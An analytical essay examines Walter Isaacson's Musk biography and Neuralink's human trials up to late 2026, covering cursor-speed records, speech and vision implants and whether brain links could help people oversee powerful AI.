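Several reviewers thought Isaacson was too close to Musk. Tarnoff calls the biography an admiring account "dominated by Musk's voice and point of view". Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times wrote that Isaacson "mostly accepts Musk's confident prognostications as gospel", and Will Oremus of The Washington Post worried that Isaacson relied heavily on Musk as a source. Both complaints appear in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Is ‘Too Close to His Subject,’ Reviewers Say*. Jill Lepore complained in The New Yorker that the book "raises infinitely more questions than it answers", as quoted in The Week's *Walter Isaacson's 'Elon Musk' can 'scarcely contain its subject'*.

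The reviewers say little about Neuralink. Tarnoff never names the company, though he remarks that runaway AI has been a staple of science fiction since the genre began. The round-up in TheWrap does not mention it either. Schwartz includes "telepathy" in a list of Musk's grand visions but does not discuss it further. Lepore's review, which Reader Supported News reprints as *How Elon Musk Went from Superhero to Supervillain*, counts six companies that Musk runs or nearly runs, and Neuralink is one of the six on Isaacson's own list. The general charge therefore needs checking against the Neuralink material.

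Merchant's version is too strong. Isaacson says in the book that Musk's deadlines usually slip, and he told Fridman that Musk was "way too optimistic" about self-driving cars. But he is much less skeptical about whether Musk's projects would achieve their purpose than about when they will arrive, and for Neuralink the question of purpose is more important. Jennifer Szalai's criticism in The New York Times is more accurate, although she was writing about Musk's theory that a "woke-mind virus" would keep people from reaching other planets. She wished Isaacson had pushed Musk to explain what the theory meant. Isaacson could also have pushed him to explain the idea of an AI that is an extension of someone's will.

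Isaacson defends his approach as close observation. He told Fridman that he had spent a hundred hours or more watching Musk, often from five feet away, and that he tries to report what happened and "let you form your own judgment". He divides writers into preachers and storytellers and wants to be a storyteller. The journalist Andrew Hill told Five Books that Isaacson reports events but hardly ever says how significant they are.

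Without Isaacson's method, there would be no record of the silence before "Delete", and he is probably right that his opinions would have aged worse than his scenes. The method is well suited to judging Musk's sincerity, because a patient observer can see whether he says the same thing in private as in public. But Isaacson had no superintelligence to observe, so he could not see whether one would obey a person with an implant. He could observe only what Musk believed about this, and readers cannot form their own judgment from one side of the argument.

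Isaacson's rule about sources further narrowed the book's view. He told Fridman that all his interviews were on the record and that he does not print anonymous quotations. This protects Musk from unfair attacks and lets readers see where each story came from. However, most of the half-dozen former Neuralink employees who spoke to Kahn and Vanian asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements or angering Musk. A biographer who accepts only named sources will tend to hear less from people like them and more from people still on good terms with Musk.

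Isaacson also acknowledged to Fridman that biographers "distort history a bit" by building the story around one person. In Chapter 65, for example, the engineers solve the problem, but the scene is about Musk. Earlier in the same conversation, Isaacson predicted that in fifty or a hundred years people would remember Musk, apart from space travel, mainly for AI that acts in the physical world, meaning the Optimus robot and self-driving cars. He was responding to a point about robots, so the prediction is limited evidence of how he rates Neuralink. Still, if an implant had kept superintelligence under human control, people would surely remember Musk for that first.

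## What the implants have done since the book

Neuralink opened recruitment for its first human trial on 19 September 2023, a week after the biography went on sale, so Isaacson could describe only what the implant did in animals. Later trials provide evidence on the measurable part of Musk's argument, which concerns how fast the link is and in which direction information travels.

### The first patient

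Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016, received Neuralink's first human implant on 28 January 2024. Fourteen months earlier, Musk had promised human trials within six months. According to *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and Neuralink's robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement.

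Arbaugh's motor cortex still produces signals when he tries to move, although they no longer reach his muscles. The implant picks up electrical pulses from nearby nerve cells through 1,024 electrodes and sends the data wirelessly to a computer. Software decodes the intended movement and moves a cursor to match, as it did with Pager the monkey. Arbaugh had previously used a mouth-held stick, which a caregiver had to put in place and he could use only when upright. With the implant he could play chess and Civilization VI lying in bed. He used it for 69 hours in one week, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024).

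Neuralink measures speed with a task in which a person clicks squares on a grid as they light up one at a time. According to Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*, the score combines speed and accuracy, so wrong clicks lower it. A correct click on a larger grid is worth more bits because it selects from more squares. On a 900-square grid, a correct click is worth about log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits, so 8 bits a second would mean one correct click roughly every 1.2 seconds.

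Arbaugh scored 4.6 bits a second in his first research session, a world record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant. In the following weeks, some of the threads pulled out of his brain, and his daily best fell to about 2. Arbaugh put the loss at 85 percent, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Neuralink's engineers changed the software rather than operating again. They made the recording software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of nerve cells, improved how it translated signals into cursor movements, and redesigned parts of the interface. By May 2024, Arbaugh had reached 8.0 bits a second.

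The fan site ElonX, in *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, gives his later record as 9.51 and reports that only about 15 percent of his electrodes, roughly 150, were active. He had more than doubled his first score after losing the use of most of his electrodes. Better software made up for the loss, at least for moving a cursor.

### Speeds since then

| When reported | User | Bits per second |
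|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Arbaugh, first session | 4.6 |
| May 2024 | Arbaugh, after threads retracted | about 2 |
| May 2024 | Arbaugh, after software changes | 8.0 |
| January 2026 | A participant named Nick, in his first week | over 10 |
| October 2026 | Neuralink's record | 11.32 |
| May 2024 | Neuralink engineers using a mouse | about 10 |

People without a disability typically manage 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, and several participants have exceeded that range, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Nick also uses his implant to feed himself with a robotic arm. Neuralink attributes the October record to software that its engineers first trained on 50,000 hours of unlabeled brain recordings. The software also kept working for weeks without recalibration, which may matter more than the record to someone who relies on it every day.

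For a person who cannot move their hands, matching a mouse is a major achievement. It is also roughly the speed at which progress should slow if Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second is right. The scores do not prove them right, because everyone doing the grid task has to see each square and aim at it, which would limit even a perfect implant. The scores also do not measure how much a person has to tell a computer, because the computer chooses every square and so already has the answer the person is sending.

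### Speech

In March 2026 Neuralink released a video of Kenneth Shock, a man with ALS, speaking through an implant. ForkLog's *Neuralink Patient Plays World of Warcraft Using Mind Control* describes how the software identifies phonemes, the smallest distinctive sounds of a language, assembles them into words and plays them in his original voice. According to hi-tech.ua's *Neuralink voiced the thoughts of a person who cannot speak*, Shock trained the software by first speaking phrases aloud, then mouthing them silently, and finally making no movement.

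A rival academic group has published more detailed results. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, working in a consortium called BrainGate, gave an implant to Casey Harrell, who also has ALS. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) reports that he used it for more than 248 hours of conversation. By the final session, the system got 97.5 percent of words right with a 125,000-word vocabulary, at an average of 31.6 words a minute, according to *A Lost Voice Regained*. *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*, a summary by the competitor Paradromics, reports that in a later BrainGate study a man with ALS used an implant at home for nearly two years, with over 99 percent accuracy and no researchers present.

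At one bit per character, 31.6 words a minute is about 3 bits a second, less than Arbaugh achieved by clicking squares. An earlier Stanford implant reached 62 words a minute, or about 6 bits a second, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*. Yet most people would surely give up a fast cursor to talk to their families. Bits per second are a poor measure of an implant's value to its user, and Musk's case for symbiosis relies heavily on them.

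Harrell's system also uses a large language model to help choose what he says. The software produces the 100 likeliest sentences, the model helps rank them, and a synthetic voice reads out the top one. This corrects many errors, but it favors what people usually say, so the system could choose a common sentence over the unusual one he meant. The Digital Speaker's *From Thought to Sound in 10ms* reports that a newer version from the same laboratory turns brain signals directly into sound, including pitch and singing, in about 10 milliseconds. Skipping the text stage gives the user more direct control over the result.

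### Whether more electrodes would make the link faster

Musk's defenders can reasonably object that these devices are too early to judge the technology by. Vance points out that the first implant would by definition be the worst the company ever made. Neuralink plans to go from 1,024 electrodes to more than 3,000 in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*. Samsung has shipped test versions of a fourth-generation Neuralink chip and plans full production in 2027, according to *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026). A competing device already has 4,096 electrodes, according to PC Gamer's *A new brain-computer interface from the co-founder of Neuralink*.

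In people, however, Neuralink's electrode count has stayed at 1,024 since Arbaugh's operation. The best cursor score rose from 8.0 bits per second in May 2024 to 11.32 in October 2026, about 40 percent in 29 months. At that rate, speeds would double roughly every five years. Musk said they would "maybe" reach a megabit per second by 2029, which would require more than 16 doublings in under three years, or one every two months.

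A better device could break that trend. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics says its implant transfers more than 200 bits a second on a test the company designed, over 20 times Neuralink's early results. But the test was preclinical, so no person was choosing what to send. It shows that a device can extract more information from a brain, which few neuroscientists would dispute. Whether a person could deliberately produce 200 bits a second still has to be tested in human users.

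Threads may have a physical limit too, since each one displaces some brain tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible alternative, in which a surgeon lays laboratory-grown nerve cells on the brain's surface and the cells grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send signals back. This design would suit Musk's purpose much better than threads, but it is only a patent so far.

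### Sending information into the brain

Arbaugh's implant sends data only from his brain to the computer. Neuralink is trying to send data the other way with Blindsight, which would transmit a camera's images to electrodes in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Stimulating the visual cortex produces phosphenes, spots of light that a person sees without using their eyes.

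In June 2025 Musk said the first human vision implants would come within six to twelve months. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* found in October 2026 that the deadline had passed without one. Musk then said that the device, Blindsight, was ready "from an engineering standpoint" and was waiting for regulators, according to *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight* (Edwards, 2026). On 4 December, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (Delgado, 2026) reported that Musk expected the first operation "soon". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation in 2024, which speeds up review but is not approval.

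Another group has already put visual information into people's brains. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center announced that surgeons had implanted a third blind patient with a wireless device developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the team compares the result to seeing through the holes of a colander. The device may help patients with simple visual tasks, but it won't let them recognize a face, read or do without a cane.

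Vision this coarse would still help someone who sees nothing, but neither device is designed to send anything as complex as an idea.

### Joining a person to an AI

Vance writes that while other people talk to AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain". His implant does much less than that. It lets him control a cursor, which he can use to open a chatbot just as other people do with a mouse. The decoding software uses machine learning but, like Pager's decoder, has no goals of its own.

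The language model in Harrell's system is the closest any of these implants has come to Musk's idea, but it only helps choose among sentences. None of the trials tests whether a person with an implant can supervise a powerful AI better than a person with a keyboard. Researchers could study this before superintelligence exists by giving implant users and keyboard users the same AI agent and counting how many of its mistakes each group caught. If the implant users did no better, a faster implant would need some other justification as a safety measure.

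### Medicine, enhancement and AI safety

Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025, 21 in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. On 25 November 2026, it announced that it had FDA permission to begin LINK, a pivotal trial (a late-stage study whose results can support an application to sell a device). People with ALS may be eligible. According to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last. The implant remains experimental, and a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval.

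Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, wants to implant an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030. He first described the plan in Seoul in 2025, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reported it in May 2026. The target is later than the 2025 to 2027 Musk guessed when he spoke to Urban, and one volunteer is far fewer than the large numbers of people his safety argument depends on.

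In public, Musk and Neuralink now mostly describe the work as medicine. In October 2026 Musk presented the implants as treatments for paralysis and blindness, and said he hoped they would eventually help people walk again, according to *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Of the 50 entries on Neuralink's list of updates since 2019, only one mentions AI in its title or summary, a May 2026 talk by Seo about building a bridge between the brain and AI. Musk still made the older argument in September 2026, in remarks to Chinese television. A company seeking approval for a medical device would be expected to emphasize medicine, so this emphasis reveals little about which purpose matters most to him.

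AI is advancing much faster than the implants. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. If Patel and Seo are both right, AI will reach that level at about the time the first healthy person receives an implant.
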